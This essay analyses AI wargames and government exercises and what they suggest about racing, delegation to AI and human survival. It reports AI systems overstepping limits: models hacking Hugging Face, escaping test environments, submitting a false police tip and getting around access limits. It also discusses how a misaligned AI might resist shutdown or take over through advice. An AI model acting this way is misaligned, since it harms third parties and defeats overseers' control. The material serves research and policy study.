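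When the American player understood what was happening, two minutes remained and the United States had already used both its actions. The player thought of invading Alphabet only after time had run out. China attacked Alphabet's headquarters and servers, which left the company with one unit of talent for its attempt at AGI, and the attempt failed. The American president responded to the Chinese attack with nuclear weapons, and the United States was left close to collapse. With no serious rival left, China could spend years checking its AI before deploying it. A roll of a ten-sided die determined that the AI was safe, and China used it to secure its rule over the world.

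The Alphabet player said the biggest mistake of the game was doing the research openly. They thought Alphabet should have kept it secret or built up support first, but they had not understood how secret actions worked. The game master agreed that a real Alphabet could plausibly have hidden the project. The China player doubted that real politicians would recognise an AGI project so readily. So the rules made the violation much easier to spot than it would be in reality, and a real company that did the same research might have met no resistance until the project was finished.

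China's secret build-up was only part of the cause. It led the Americans to bend the agreement, but Alphabet then went further than they had agreed to, for reasons to do with its own lead and the companies outside the agreement. Nobody had planned to put the world at risk. The American player was disturbed by how easily they had come to support Alphabet's attempt, and decided that it would have been better for another team to win than for everyone to lose.

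That is hard to act on in a game where either one team wins or everyone loses. A player who mainly wants to win sees little difference between losing to China and losing to a misaligned AI. The American player admitted to setting such thoughts aside for the sake of a competitive game, and wanted a version in which everyone could win together. A real chief executive would presumably care more about the difference between the two losses, though perhaps less than we would hope.

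### OpenAI at The Curve

The AI Futures Project's game doesn't award points, but its players have raced too. In November 2024, two groups played an early version, set in 2026, at The Curve, a conference for people with differing views on AI. In one group, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly AI newsletter, played OpenAI and tried to act as its chief executive, Sam Altman, would.

Mowshowitz is much more worried about AI than the average executive, but kept this out of the role. The character gave the alignment team whatever it insisted on and took its worries seriously, but otherwise paid no attention to alignment. Mowshowitz thought this was, if anything, generous to Altman. The company's caution therefore depended on how firmly the person playing its safety team pushed for it. If that player had been timid or had missed a problem, the company would have been less careful without the chief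 executive ever deciding to take a risk.

At one point OpenAI took its concerns about alignment to the president, but the woman playing Donald Trump was busy with geopolitics and didn't respond. Mowshowitz enjoyed the realism. The result matters because asking the government to step in is one of the few ways a company leader can slow down without letting a rival pass, and if the president is busy, the company is again left to decide alone.

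The United States then combined its AI projects into one, and Altman and Elon Musk fought over who would run it. A die roll gave Musk the job, so Mowshowitz switched from playing Altman to playing Musk. He thought afterwards that some events in such a game depend heavily on chance, while players get pulled toward other events whatever else happens.

Everyone handed decisions to the AIs even though Kulveit, who played the AIs, hadn't manipulated anyone, so this belonged to the second kind. The humans survived because the alignment roll happened to be very favourable. The AIs turned out to want something close to "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought about it for longer. There was a pause at the end, but Mowshowitz judged it too loose to work and thought misaligned AIs would presumably have prevented a stricter one.

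Mowshowitz also concluded that players who might be in a lucky world should take care not to ruin it. Even with aligned AIs, the game could have gone badly, for instance through a conflict between the humans. He thought the result depended heavily on when AIs gain particular abilities, especially superhuman persuasion. A reader of the newsletter added that players who see they can no longer win should still try to avoid the worst outcomes.

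### Why everyone delegates

Leaders delegate to their AIs to keep up with competitors. Once AIs become better and faster than people at research and strategy, a company that waits for humans to approve each decision falls behind one that doesn't. Competitors have AIs of about the same quality, so a leader who expects them to delegate will do it too rather than lose to them. The competitors' leaders reason the same way, so all of them delegate, including those who would have preferred that nobody did. In this scenario, leaders will delegate to a misaligned AI without being tricked, as long as it is useful and gives them no reason to stop.

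A small calculation shows how much a leader's best choice depends on what they expect other leaders to do. Suppose two companies are tied, and each values winning at 10, a rival's victory at 2, a slow and careful advance by both at 6, and an AI takeover at 0. Both use similar methods, so their AIs are either all aligned or all misaligned, with probability *m* of being misaligned. If a misaligned AI makes the decisions at either company, it takes over.

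Suppose first that the rival is certain to delegate. Holding back is then worth 2(1 − *m*). Delegating gives an even chance of winning, so it is worth 6(1 − *m*), which is the chance that the AIs are aligned multiplied by the average of 10 and 2. Delegating is worth three times as much as holding back, however dangerous the AIs are, because holding back doesn't protect the company from its rival's AI.

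If the rival is certain to hold back, the company gets 6 by also holding back and 10(1 − *m*) by delegating, so it should hold back if *m* is above 40%. Real leaders can't be certain what their rival will do. If the chance of misalignment is 50%, the company should hold back only if it thinks the chance that its rival will delegate is below one in three. A leader who thinks delegating has a 50% chance of ending in a takeover can therefore still choose it because they moderately suspect that a competitor will delegate.

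The numbers are invented, but they help show what could break the argument, such as trust. If the companies can check on each other, their suspicion may fall below the threshold, and both will wait. Mowshowitz made the same exception for the case where everyone somehow agrees not to delegate. The Singapore Agreement was an attempt at this, and it failed partly because it left out several companies and had nobody to enforce it.

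Fear of misalignment can also lead companies to hold back, if it is strong enough. A company that puts the chance of misalignment at 80% should hold back unless it is more than about 83% sure that its rival will delegate. A convincing warning shot could raise all the leaders' estimates at once, and each would know that the others had seen it.

Leaders could also come to care less about losing. If a rival's victory is worth 8 to them instead of 2, perhaps because the companies have agreed to share the benefits, the threshold at a 50% risk rises from one in three to two in three. Alphabet's belief that it should be the one to build AGI lowers the threshold. Nearly every company can find a reason to think it is the most responsible, and the more firmly its leader believes this, the worse a rival's victory looks.

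The conclusion also depends on the assumption that the AIs are either all aligned or all misaligned. If the risk from each company's AI is instead independent, and one misaligned AI is enough for a takeover, then a second company that delegates adds to the danger. With the same numbers, it should refuse to delegate, even when it knows its rival has done so, if the risk from each AI is above two thirds. That threshold is high, and companies that hire from the same pool of researchers and use similar training methods probably make similar mistakes.

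A company with a long lead can use some of it to run tests. In the "Slowdown" ending of *AI 2027*, the leading company learns that its best model is misaligned and shuts it down. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) instead gives the leader two strong competitors that are only a month behind, because several companies seemed to be competing for the lead at the beginning of 2026. If the leader stops for two months of testing, it falls to third place unless the others stop too.

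The argument is weakest where it treats delegation as a single choice. Companies delegate by degrees, and can let an AI write all their code while people keep control of the money, the computers and the off switch. The precautions that Adler took from insider-threat work are meant for this kind of partial delegation. They slow a company down, but perhaps only slightly, in which case a leader could keep them without losing the race. In a game with half-hour rounds, players have little time to work out which powers to keep, so it is easier to announce "we let the AI handle it."

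A real event in the summer of 2026 partly tested how company leaders act when an AI has visibly failed to appear harmless. OpenAI's models hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026), Altman was in Washington that same week to push for a speedy rollout of the model involved. OpenAI reportedly didn't notice the attack until after someone had notified the FBI. Mowshowitz's portrayal of Altman, who at least took the alignment team's worries to the president, seems fairly kind by comparison, although a lobbying trip is little evidence of what tests the company was running.

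Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026, more than 1,100 AI industry employees signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Before the letter, two OpenAI models had reportedly escaped from a closed testing environment. The signatories included co-founders of Anthropic and OpenAI's chief scientist, who have more say over their companies than most employees. Their appeal to the government is what we would expect if the argument is right, because someone who wants to slow down but fears being overtaken has to ask for a rule that binds everybody.

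### The companies' own rehearsals

Real AI companies hold exercises too. In June 2024, federal officials, AI companies and cybersecurity firms ran their first joint simulation of a cyberattack involving a critical AI system. Participants told Axios that such an attack would need a different playbook from a typical hack (*Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation*, 2024). The exercise was about the technical emergency and who should respond to it.

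Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, reported that by the autumn of 2026 top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately gaming out a public and political revolt after an AI catastrophe. The catastrophe they expect is most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, or even power and water. It could start with a swarm of rogue agents that breaks out of a company's internal testing, or with a criminal who finds a new use for a model already on sale. Many industry insiders told Curi they expected a major event within six to twelve months.

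The scenario resembles RAND's Robot Insurgency, but the executives are preparing to be blamed, though blame could be hard to assign. In one recent case, a hacker allegedly used Chinese AI models to steal the data of tens of thousands of South Korean bank customers, then asked Anthropic's Claude Code to help find places to sell it.

The planners assume that Democrats will come out of the midterm elections stronger and move fast to shut AI down. They expect this to be difficult because Congress may be out of its depth, the economy has come to depend on building AI infrastructure, and nobody can recall the open-weight models that anyone can already download. Some Democrats have proposed a pause or a ban on superintelligence. Some in both parties and in the industry support requiring a "kill switch" on advanced AI, though experts doubt that anyone could turn off every AI system.

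Curi reports that the planning includes looking for worst cases but focuses mainly on racing to educate members of Congress. The executives know that regulation has no chance of passing for now, and want to shape the laws that politicians will turn to after the first catastrophe. Curi doesn't describe them rehearsing the choices that matter most in the researchers' games: whether to delay a model, how much to delegate to it, or what to do if a rival won't wait. The companies may well practise those elsewhere. OpenAI told Curi that its teams work through a range of scenarios to be prepared, and do not treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

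If the executives are right about the timing, their preparation could decide whether the companies ever get the binding rule their employees asked for. Such a rule would be much easier to pass after a catastrophe, and a Democratic aide pointed out to Curi that Washington had cooperated during COVID and the 2008 financial crisis. The companies that had rehearsed would have a draft ready, and each would have spent months considering which limits it could accept and which would hurt its competitors more.

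## What do people do when they play governments?

Only a government can make a rule that binds every AI company. In the games, government players usually have the power to do this, but they tend to focus first on other things, above all what rival countries are doing.

The most detailed record of such players comes from Robot Insurgency, the RAND scenario in which rogue AI agents attack the world's machines. According to figures from Smith and colleagues, 50 people took part in the four runs. Seventeen were current or former members of the US government, seven of them senior enough to count as principals, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. One group consisted of eleven people from government, while another had eleven analysts, nine of them junior, and one government staff member. RAND invited officials whose offices dealt with AI or had security duties that AGI might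 affect, and some others because they had shown an interest in the subject, so the players probably knew more about AI than a real cabinet would.

### Who did it?

In turn one, the players don't know who launched the attack. All four groups discussed the likely culprit, because the best response to one suspect would rule out the best response to another.

The players said that if China was behind the attack, it was an act of war and would call for an assertive response to keep China from moving elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. An attack by terrorists might call for a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If a rogue AI was responsible, the United States would need China's help very quickly to lock down networks before the AI spread further. The players thought it would be very difficult to mobilise against China and seek close cooperation with it at the same time.

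Wrongly mobilising against China could do much more harm than wrongly asking it for help. A government that asks for help by mistake loses time and perhaps gives away what it knows about the attack. One that mobilises by mistake may start a war, or find a week later that it has threatened the partner it needs most. The scenario is well suited to exposing a mistaken mobilisation, since turn two reveals that AI agents were responsible. But every group gets the same briefing in turn two, whatever it did in turn one, so no group had to ask for help from a China it had just threatened.

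All four groups also worried about further attacks. Players said that uncertainty about these would push them toward more aggressive responses and more preventive action, even if it was disruptive. Having less information also made it harder for them to tell whom to use force against.

The players called some steps "no-regret" options because they made sense whoever was responsible for the attack. These included strengthening the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. A government could do most of this before any attack.

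### What the American players found missing

Every group wanted to shut down machines that the attacker might control, but questioned whether the government could do it. The players did not know which machines were most at risk, or what turning them off would do to the economy. For a list of infrastructure to unplug, they fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's critical sectors, which didn't help them decide what to unplug first. They would also need help from the companies that make and run the machines, and some of those companies would be foreign.

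Two groups that worked backwards from the crisis discussed putting shutdown switches in networked products, which raised concerns about security and civil rights. A switch may also fail once an attacker controls the device, so some players wanted switches physically built into the machines.

In turn two, all the groups wanted to attack the AI agents but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. These weapons disable electronics, presumably including some that the government was trying to save. The players wanted backups for the systems behind finance, food and health care, because they expected the AI to have compromised the originals, possibly beyond recovery.

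All four groups made plans that required coordinating with companies, foreign governments and civil society on a large scale. Players in only one group pointed out that the AI had probably compromised much of the world's telecommunications, so the government could not rely on its usual ways of contacting people. This is easy to miss when everyone the players need to talk to is sitting at the same table.

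The government also lacked people who could study the AI. Players wanted to capture copies of it, trace its origin or owner, and tell an accident from a deliberate attack. Many noted that most AI experts work for private companies, and they were unsure whether the government should build its own team or arrange for quick help from the AI laboratories. At least some players in every group also wanted a plan for continuing to develop AI during the crisis, because they expected that defending against AI cyberattacks would require AI. They may be right, but this would mean relying on new, hastily built AI systems during a crisis that AI had caused.

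Players disagreed most clearly about what to ask of the public, which two of the groups discussed. In turn one they mostly wanted to prevent panic. Once they knew about the rogue AI, some players thought civilians should help, as in civil defence, perhaps by destroying machines that could be dangerous. Others objected that vigilantes might wreck equipment the country needed to end the crisis. Neither group reached a consensus, though both agreed that the government needed something to tell people.

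Many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible if AI agents had spread as far as the briefing described. That makes their long list of missing capabilities hard to assess. For example, players wanted a back channel to Beijing, but nobody could try using one, so the exercise can't show whether it would have helped. Smith and colleagues suggest giving future players some of the missing capabilities, such as rapid attribution of the attack, to see what changes. That would test their value much better than asking players what they wished they had.

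### Three European cabinets

RAND's European exercises, published in July 2026, gave senior officials from Germany, the Netherlands and France a different crisis to handle. In each session, 15 to 20 of them played cabinet members. RAND developed the exercises with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, and Mila, a research institute in Quebec. In the scenario, criminals are using an advanced AI model called FlowGPT to carry out large-scale cyberattacks, and the players' own government has publicly backed and funded the company that makes the model.

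These players already knew which AI model the attackers were using. But nobody had agreed beforehand on what would count as a national crisis, so they spent time arguing about whether they faced one or a more routine operational problem rather than responding.

Acting against FlowGPT's developer was awkward for the participants because it meant admitting their own failure and turning on a company they had treated as a strategic asset. The government also had no reliable way to assess how dangerous the model was, so it depended on what the developer chose to report. A developer in this position has a reason to describe the problem as manageable. The participants did see one advantage in having paid for the model, since governments could use public funding and purchasing to demand more information.

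This leverage disappeared in turn two, when an equally capable model came out with open weights. A minister can ask FlowGPT's developer to restrict access, but no one can restrict access to a model that anyone can download. Players had ideas for protecting critical systems, including simulated attacks to find their weak points. But their national agencies had never assessed how exposed those systems were to AI-enabled attacks, so the players couldn't tell which systems to protect first.

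They also debated whether to share intelligence about the threat with only a few trusted allies or more widely, even with potential adversaries. International negotiations were too slow to help much during the crisis. The Europeans found that giving specific, practical information to the people and organisations most exposed was more useful than broad warnings or silence. The American groups might have made more progress in their argument about the public if they had started with that option.

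The same issues dominated the discussion in all three countries. All three groups played the same scenario, which was bound to raise many of these issues, though the gaps may also be common to European governments. FlowGPT does what criminals ask of it, so the sessions are evidence of how governments organise themselves in an AI emergency, but only indirect evidence of how they would deal with an AI that had aims of its own.

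Other RAND games have even less to do with AI takeover. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen et al., 2026) reports on ten exercises about the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Shenk, Girven et al., 2026) covers 26 games about economic disruption, played between April 2025 and May 2026. In nearly all of those 26 games, players warned that AGI could displace entire categories of workers and overwhelm existing safety nets.

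### A worried America and a worried China

In the AI Futures Project's exercise, unlike in RAND's, government actions have consequences. One participant played two versions that differed mainly in which government was worried about AI.

In the first, which resembled a proposal called "Plan A", the US executive branch was far more worried and more competent than the players expected a real one to be. It led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible. The pause succeeded, and the humans won easily.

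In the second game, "Optimal China", China had the worried and competent government. It regarded both the risk to human survival and American dominance in AI as unacceptable. The AI companies, the safety community and Europe behaved roughly as the players thought their real counterparts would. The AIs won easily, partly by advising humans who were already in conflict.

The first game is based on *AI 2040* (2026), a scenario by the AI Futures Project subtitled "Plan A", which the group presents as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the United States and China agree to slow AI down, and each can check what the other is doing. Superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The United States keeps its lead in computing power, but AI developers have to publish their research, so China can catch up on methods.

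These were single games, so they are weak evidence that everything depends on whether Washington is worried. Players in the Plan A exercises also start with a large advantage. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), Kokotajlo explains that the organisers tell players at the start that the United States and China have already informally agreed to a deal of this kind. The players still have to work out the details and decide whether to go through with it, but they don't have to get two rival governments to want a deal in the first place.

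By July 2026 the group had run about 100 games, about ten of them Plan A games. Kokotajlo said these had gone much better on average, but some failed badly. In one, the players limited the computing power used to develop AI but didn't require any openness about research. Few people could work with the AIs, so there was little progress on alignment after a couple of years. Then a new American administration lifted the limits, development raced ahead, and misaligned AIs took over. Kokotajlo thought something like this had happened about twice. In another game the AIs were aligned, but the US president became a dictator and divided the world with Xi Jinping. Europe and many Americans tried to stop this, apparently without much success.

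### What each side gets if the talks fail

A negotiator's strength depends largely on what happens if there is no deal. In the Plan A game, the United States could fall back on racing, which it would probably win, at some risk of an AI takeover. China's alternative was to lose the race and face the same risk, so it was happy to accept almost any deal that gave it a share of the future. China made a counterproposal, but even economic partners such as Brazil would not support it, because they were afraid to oppose the United States.

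In "Optimal China", China wanted a pause the most, but it was behind. The United States and its leading company did not care much about the risk of takeover, so they saw a pause as giving up a likely victory for very little. Even a lead on safety would not give China anything to offer them.

Suppose that the United States has a 90% chance of beating China if they race, that racing carries a 50% risk of AI takeover, and that a deal cuts this risk to 10%. If there is no takeover, the future is worth 100, and the winner of a race gets all of it. For an American government that takes the takeover risk into account, the race is worth 0.5 × 0.9 × 100 = 45. A deal that gives America a share *s* of the future is worth 0.9 × 100*s*, so America should accept any share above one half. A China that ignores the takeover risk expects 10 from the race and should accept any share above a tenth. They can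 therefore agree on any Chinese share between 10% and 50%.

If only China is worried, America sees no risk in the race and values it at 90, so it will give up at most a tenth of the future. China values the race at 0.5 × 0.1 × 100 = 5, and could in theory settle for about 6%. Any deal therefore has to give China between 6% and 10%. That range disappears if the pause itself leaves the Americans more than about 4 points worse off, for example because they have to wait longer for the benefits of superintelligence. And a China that finds American dominance unacceptable would probably not be satisfied with a tenth.

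China's worry thus weakens its own bargaining position. China will settle for less because racing looks worse to it, but its worry doesn't make racing look any worse to the United States. In Plan A, worry weakens the American position in the same way, but there the United States has a great deal it can give away.

Computing power gives leverage because it helps determine who would win the race. With more chips, a country can run more AI researchers and train larger models. If China could reduce the American chance of winning from 90% to 60%, even an unworried United States should be willing to give up 40% of the future instead of 10%. But the game starts only about nine months before superintelligence, which leaves very little time to close such a gap, even for a government that puts all its resources into it.

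The balance can also shift suddenly. At one point in "Optimal China", conventional missile strikes destroyed data centres containing much of the world's computing power. This made Taiwan, the largest source of new chips, even more important. For example, if the world's stock of chips equals two years of Taiwanese production, a month's output adds about 4% to it. If three quarters of that stock is destroyed, the same output adds about 17% to what remains. The participant thought a similar shift could happen without missiles if someone invented a much more efficient kind of AI that needed a new kind of chip.

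Kokotajlo agreed that China's situation was rough, but thought the player could have been bolder. He wanted to try again to see whether China could win by pushing harder for a deal early on. Going by the numbers above, China might use the extra time to persuade the American government that the risk of takeover really was 50%, which would raise the largest share America would offer from 10% to 50%. China would gain more from that than from the whole improvement in its computing power, and it might only take some alarming test results that Washington could check for itself. China could also threaten American data centres to make racing less attractive, but the Americans might respond with a war instead of an offer.

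The real China may not want a deal. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that Chinese leaders probably don't take the loss of control over AI very seriously and believe that time is on their side. A China that thinks it has a 60% chance of winning would want at least 60% of the future, which is more than even the worried America in the example would offer. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text of Plan A, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the group still finds Chinese agreement plausible because China shares some of America's worries about AI and, since it is losing the race, would benefit from an enforced tie. But the tie would only appeal to Chinese leaders if they believed they were losing, which Kokotajlo expects they will probably realise at some point. The Plan A team puts the chance that something like the plan happens at 5% to 20%.

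### What recurs across the formats

Governments in these games tend to act late. In the AI Futures Project's standard games, Kokotajlo said, countries outside the race usually pay little attention at first, then gradually realise that they are about to lose their power. Presidents often let the situation get out of hand until something specific happens, such as an AI escaping from a data centre, and then change course completely. In many games, though not most, the United States and China have agreed to unplug their data centres, usually too late. At The Curve, the president was too busy with geopolitics to respond to the company's warning.

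Some of this lateness comes from the games' design. The standard game begins a few months before AI research is fully automated, and RAND's begins after the attack. Kokotajlo is also encouraged by how quickly the Trump administration went from opposing all AI regulation to stopping the deployment of Anthropic's Claude, out of concern that users could get around its safeguards. But giving an order to one American company is much easier than imposing a shutdown that also has to hold in China.

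How much players look for a culprit depends on the kind of crisis. RAND's American players needed to find one because the Robot Insurgency scenario began with a violent attack and didn't reveal who was behind it. Better attribution tools would have helped them, but would be of little use against the AI in "Optimal China", which gained power mainly by giving advice, so there was no attack to investigate. A government that organises its defences around finding the attacker may be hardly prepared for an AI that gains power this way.

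Both the American and the European players depended on companies to tell them what an AI could do. The Europeans worried that the developer's account would be biased, but a developer may also not know what its AI is doing, as was reportedly true of OpenAI while its models were breaking into Hugging Face. For such cases, a government needs its own technical staff, or at least testers who don't work for the developer.

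Players give rival states a lot of attention even when an AI is the more urgent problem. In Robot Insurgency, players who wanted China's help against the rogue agents also wanted ways to deter China and others from exploiting the chaos. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) found in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* that players who saw an advantage in being first to AGI favoured more aggressive action. Some of this is reasonable, since a hostile state might well take advantage of a crisis, but habit probably contributes too. Officials have spent their careers on deterring China, whereas the players had no rules of engagement for a rogue AI and had to ask for some.

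The rivalry can continue even after a successful agreement. Kokotajlo recalled three or four games that ended in much the same way. An AI had escaped and was moving between collections of laptops to avoid the police. In response, the world's governments had shut down most data centres and were working out how to rebuild AI safely. Meanwhile, the United States, China or both were secretly running their own AI projects on smuggled chips. The players ran out of time in each game before they could find out who would win.

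## Where do the games make survival look too easy?

Humans survive some of these games, but their survival is less reassuring the more it depended on lucky dice rolls, favorable rules and cooperation between players.

### The alignment roll

In the AI Futures Project's exercise, the most important help for the humans can be a lucky roll for how aligned the AIs are, made before anyone has taken a decision. In the game at The Curve, the humans handed their decisions to the AIs and survived because this roll was so favourable. One player thought a misaligned AI was far more likely in such a scenario, and was sure the game would then have ended badly.

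A short formula shows how much the roll matters. Suppose the AI is either aligned or misaligned. Let *p* be the chance that it is aligned, and *k* the chance that humans then don't spoil their good start, for instance by going to war or letting one person seize power. Let *r* be the chance that they recover from a misaligned AI, perhaps by catching it in time and replacing it. Then

P(good ending) = *p*·*k* + (1 − *p*)·*r*

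With invented values of *k* = 0.8 and *r* = 0.1, the chance of a good ending is 0.32 + 0.06 = 0.38 if *p* is 0.4, and 0.08 + 0.09 = 0.17 if *p* is 0.1. The same players, playing equally well, survive more than twice as often in the first case, only because the list of dice results is more favorable.

Greater skill improves the players' chances only modestly. If the players in the first case become twice as good at recovering from a misaligned AI (*r* = 0.2), their chance of a good ending rises from 38% to 44%.

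The share of games that end well therefore depends mostly on the dice, so we can learn very little about the players from it until we sort the games by roll. If *p* is 0.4, about 84% of the good endings come from games where the AI was aligned from the start. Those games can help to estimate *k*, and the games with a misaligned AI can help to estimate *r*.

Sorting the games by the AI's goals leaves few in each group. Out of ten games played with *p* at 0.4, about six would have a misaligned AI. The chance that the humans lose all six is 53% if *r* is 0.1 and 26% if *r* is 0.2, so six losses would be only weak evidence for the lower value. The AI Futures Project's hundred or so games would give a better estimate if they had all used the same rules, but about ten were Plan A games, which start from a much more favorable position. Games with mixed goals, like the ones Adler rolled, need a separate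 group.

The designers are uncertain whether the first powerful AIs will be aligned, which is a good reason to set the AI's alignment with dice. A hidden roll also makes players decide whether to trust an AI without knowing its goals, as real leaders may have to. If the AI were always misaligned, anyone who had played before would know to unplug it. Even generous odds of an aligned AI do little harm in a game meant for teaching, but they mislead people who use the share of games that end well to estimate the real chance of survival.

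Intelligence Rising is less forgiving. Its rule of shared defeat sets *r* to zero, although teams can improve *p* by working on safety first.

### A person has to think for the superintelligence

In the AI Futures Project's game, *r* depends on how well the AI resists, and the AI can resist only in ways its player thinks of. Adler thought all his plans were probably worse than a real superintelligence's. The problem is small in the first round, when the AI is not yet much cleverer than its player. But the AI improves every round, so the gap is widest near the end of the game, when the players find out who wins.

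The AI player is also short of time. In Adler's game, one person had half an hour to plan several months of the AI's actions, and had to spend part of that time advising presidents and executives. About ten other people planned for everyone else. A real AI at that stage could run many copies of itself, so some could advise the president while others planned.

These limits matter for the "Slowdown" ending of *AI 2027*. A reader asked why such a capable AI would let the company shut it down. Kokotajlo granted that the AI players in the group's wargames had never tried several plausible ways of resisting a shutdown, perhaps for lack of imagination. He called the reader's objection the best the team had received.

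Kokotajlo also had a defence. An AI might be brilliant at research but mediocre at corporate politics, and the humans might decide on the shutdown without its knowledge. Resisting early is also dangerous for the AI, because a failed attempt would remove any doubt about its intentions.

The reader answered that doing nothing is dangerous too. If the humans have an 80% chance of shutting the AI down when it stays passive, an AI that cares only about surviving should prefer any plan with more than a 20% chance of success. If the chance of a shutdown is only 10%, the plan has to work more than 90% of the time. So passive play makes sense early in a game, when nobody suspects the AI, but is hard to justify once the humans start collecting evidence.

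Kokotajlo pointed out that if the AI could talk its way out of trouble, this might just be a reason to expect the scenario's other ending, in which the AI takes over. That is a fair defence of *AI 2027*, which didn't claim that the slowdown would work. But it doesn't help anyone who wants to use the games to estimate how often humans would recover from a misaligned AI, because some of the recoveries may have depended on a player overlooking an option.

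The games and the scenario also share this weakness, because each has drawn on the other. Both could be missing whatever the early players failed to think of, so a game that turns out the way the scenario did should not reassure anyone much.

This problem is greatest for people who already expect misalignment. With the invented numbers above and *p* at 0.4, recoveries account for 6 of the 38 percentage points. With *p* at 0.1, they account for 9 of the 17. A pessimist who is reassured by the games is therefore relying mostly on cases in which a human had to invent how a superintelligence would resist.

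The format favours persuasion, but a human player can only be as persuasive as a human. Some people who expect AGI think humans are already close to the limit of persuasiveness. If they are right, a charming volunteer is a reasonable stand-in for the AI. Others think an AI could start by imitating the best human persuaders, then improve on them with unlimited time to think and to rehearse each conversation against simulated listeners. A game between human players can't settle this, so the facilitator has to assume an answer.

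A facilitator could let the AI's player state a goal without explaining how the AI would achieve it, and roll dice with odds that improve as the AI becomes more capable. The AI would no longer be limited by one person's ingenuity. Its strength would depend on a number the designers picked, though players could see and dispute that number afterwards. But players would learn less about how an AI might behave, which is what many of them came to learn.

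The alignment roll is a teaching choice, but designers have a person play the AI mainly because no superintelligence has been available. The game can still teach people what it is like to depend on an adviser whose goals they don't know. But when the humans beat a misaligned AI, they have beaten a person about as intelligent as they are, playing under time pressure.

### The briefing arrives on time and is true

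Defenders need to know that something has happened, what caused it and who can stop it. In the games, they usually learn the first immediately and the other two soon afterwards.

RAND's Robot Insurgency is stricter than most, since the players don't learn who the culprit is until turn two. Smith and colleagues had two hours to study both large AI-enabled cyberattacks and the loss of control over an AI. If the second briefing had been as vague as the first, some groups would probably have kept arguing about China. Confirming the culprit was a sensible research choice, but a real committee might not get that confirmation within a week, or ever.

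Real incidents from 2026 show how slowly people can gain such knowledge. On 18 July, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), a small Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was making up example tasks and carrying them out on randomly selected web pages. One was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, where the model filled in a form and indicated that it might have information about a killing.

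The police learned of this only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They then found the tip in the website's records. It had been marked as spam and never reached an investigator. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the police criticised the company for taking two months to report the incident.

The tip was one of several cases that Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts into four groups. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form it should not have submitted, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on its web tool. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world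 impact minimal, briefed the White House and notified each agency involved.

The government thus got its information about these cases from the company that made the model. RAND's European players complained of the same dependence on the developer, but they knew which model to ask about, while the Philadelphia police had no reason to ask anyone.

Some more serious incidents took longer to discover. In July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered outside organisations' computer systems during security tests, because a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Two of those organisations had not noticed, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic found these cases by searching about 141,000 records of its models' work. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity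 incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed a fourth incident, from January. Staff found it only in August, while compiling records for the outside evaluator METR. They then widened the search to roughly 481 million records and found nothing else as severe.

To copy these delays in a game with three-month rounds, a facilitator would wait most of a round before telling players about the false police tip, and about two rounds before telling them about the January break-in. If AI progressed as fast as it does in *AI 2027*, the model behind an incident might be obsolete by the time anyone heard about the incident.

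Attribution can also be quick. Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that an AI agent had attacked it, but did not yet know which model was responsible. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that the attacker had been its own system (Willison, 2026, *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*). Five days is less than the week in RAND's scenario, but the answer came from an identifiable company that was willing to give it. Someone has to notice the model's activity, connect it to the attack and be willing to say so. If the model is one that anyone can download, the person running it may prefer to keep quiet.

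None of these incidents killed anybody, and a government would notice an attack like the one in Los Angeles within minutes. The small incidents are better compared to the period before a crisis, when an AI might be testing what it can get away with. Robot Insurgency leaves that period out, so players don't have to recognise an early warning among thousands of spam messages.

The briefings in the games are also true. Players may distrust them, but they don't find out in the next round that the intelligence was wrong. Real intelligence can be wrong, and AI can be the reason. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) relays a CNN report, based on four anonymous sources, that American forces prepared to intercept a Chinese vessel in the Middle East because intelligence indicated it was carrying parts for nuclear weapons. The forces called off the operation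 after officials worked out that an analyst's chatbot had misidentified the cargo. One of the sources called the intelligence report "entirely false" and said it had "almost started a war".

*AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) treats the episode as a more immediate danger than rogue AI because the model was working under direct human supervision. The episode is relevant to the first turn of Robot Insurgency, in which the players have to consider whether China is guilty. They worry about having too little intelligence, but a real committee might have a report that wrongly named China with high confidence, written with the help of the technology that caused the crisis. Because the episode wasn't an attack, it doesn't show how quickly investigators could identify an AI as an attacker.

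The AI Futures Project's game is more realistic on one important point, because the alignment roll usually stays hidden. But players still hear about events sooner than a real government would. Designers could change this without lengthening a session by delaying news of some incidents for a round or occasionally including a false report, and players would learn at least as much about uncertainty.

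### Agreements made in one room

In a game, the players acting as the American president and the Chinese leader sit in the same room and can quickly agree to stop building AI. Both probably chose to play because they worry about AI takeover. Adler writes that the players in his game collectively hoped to bring it to a peaceful ending. Players who share that hope may reach a deal that their characters would have refused.

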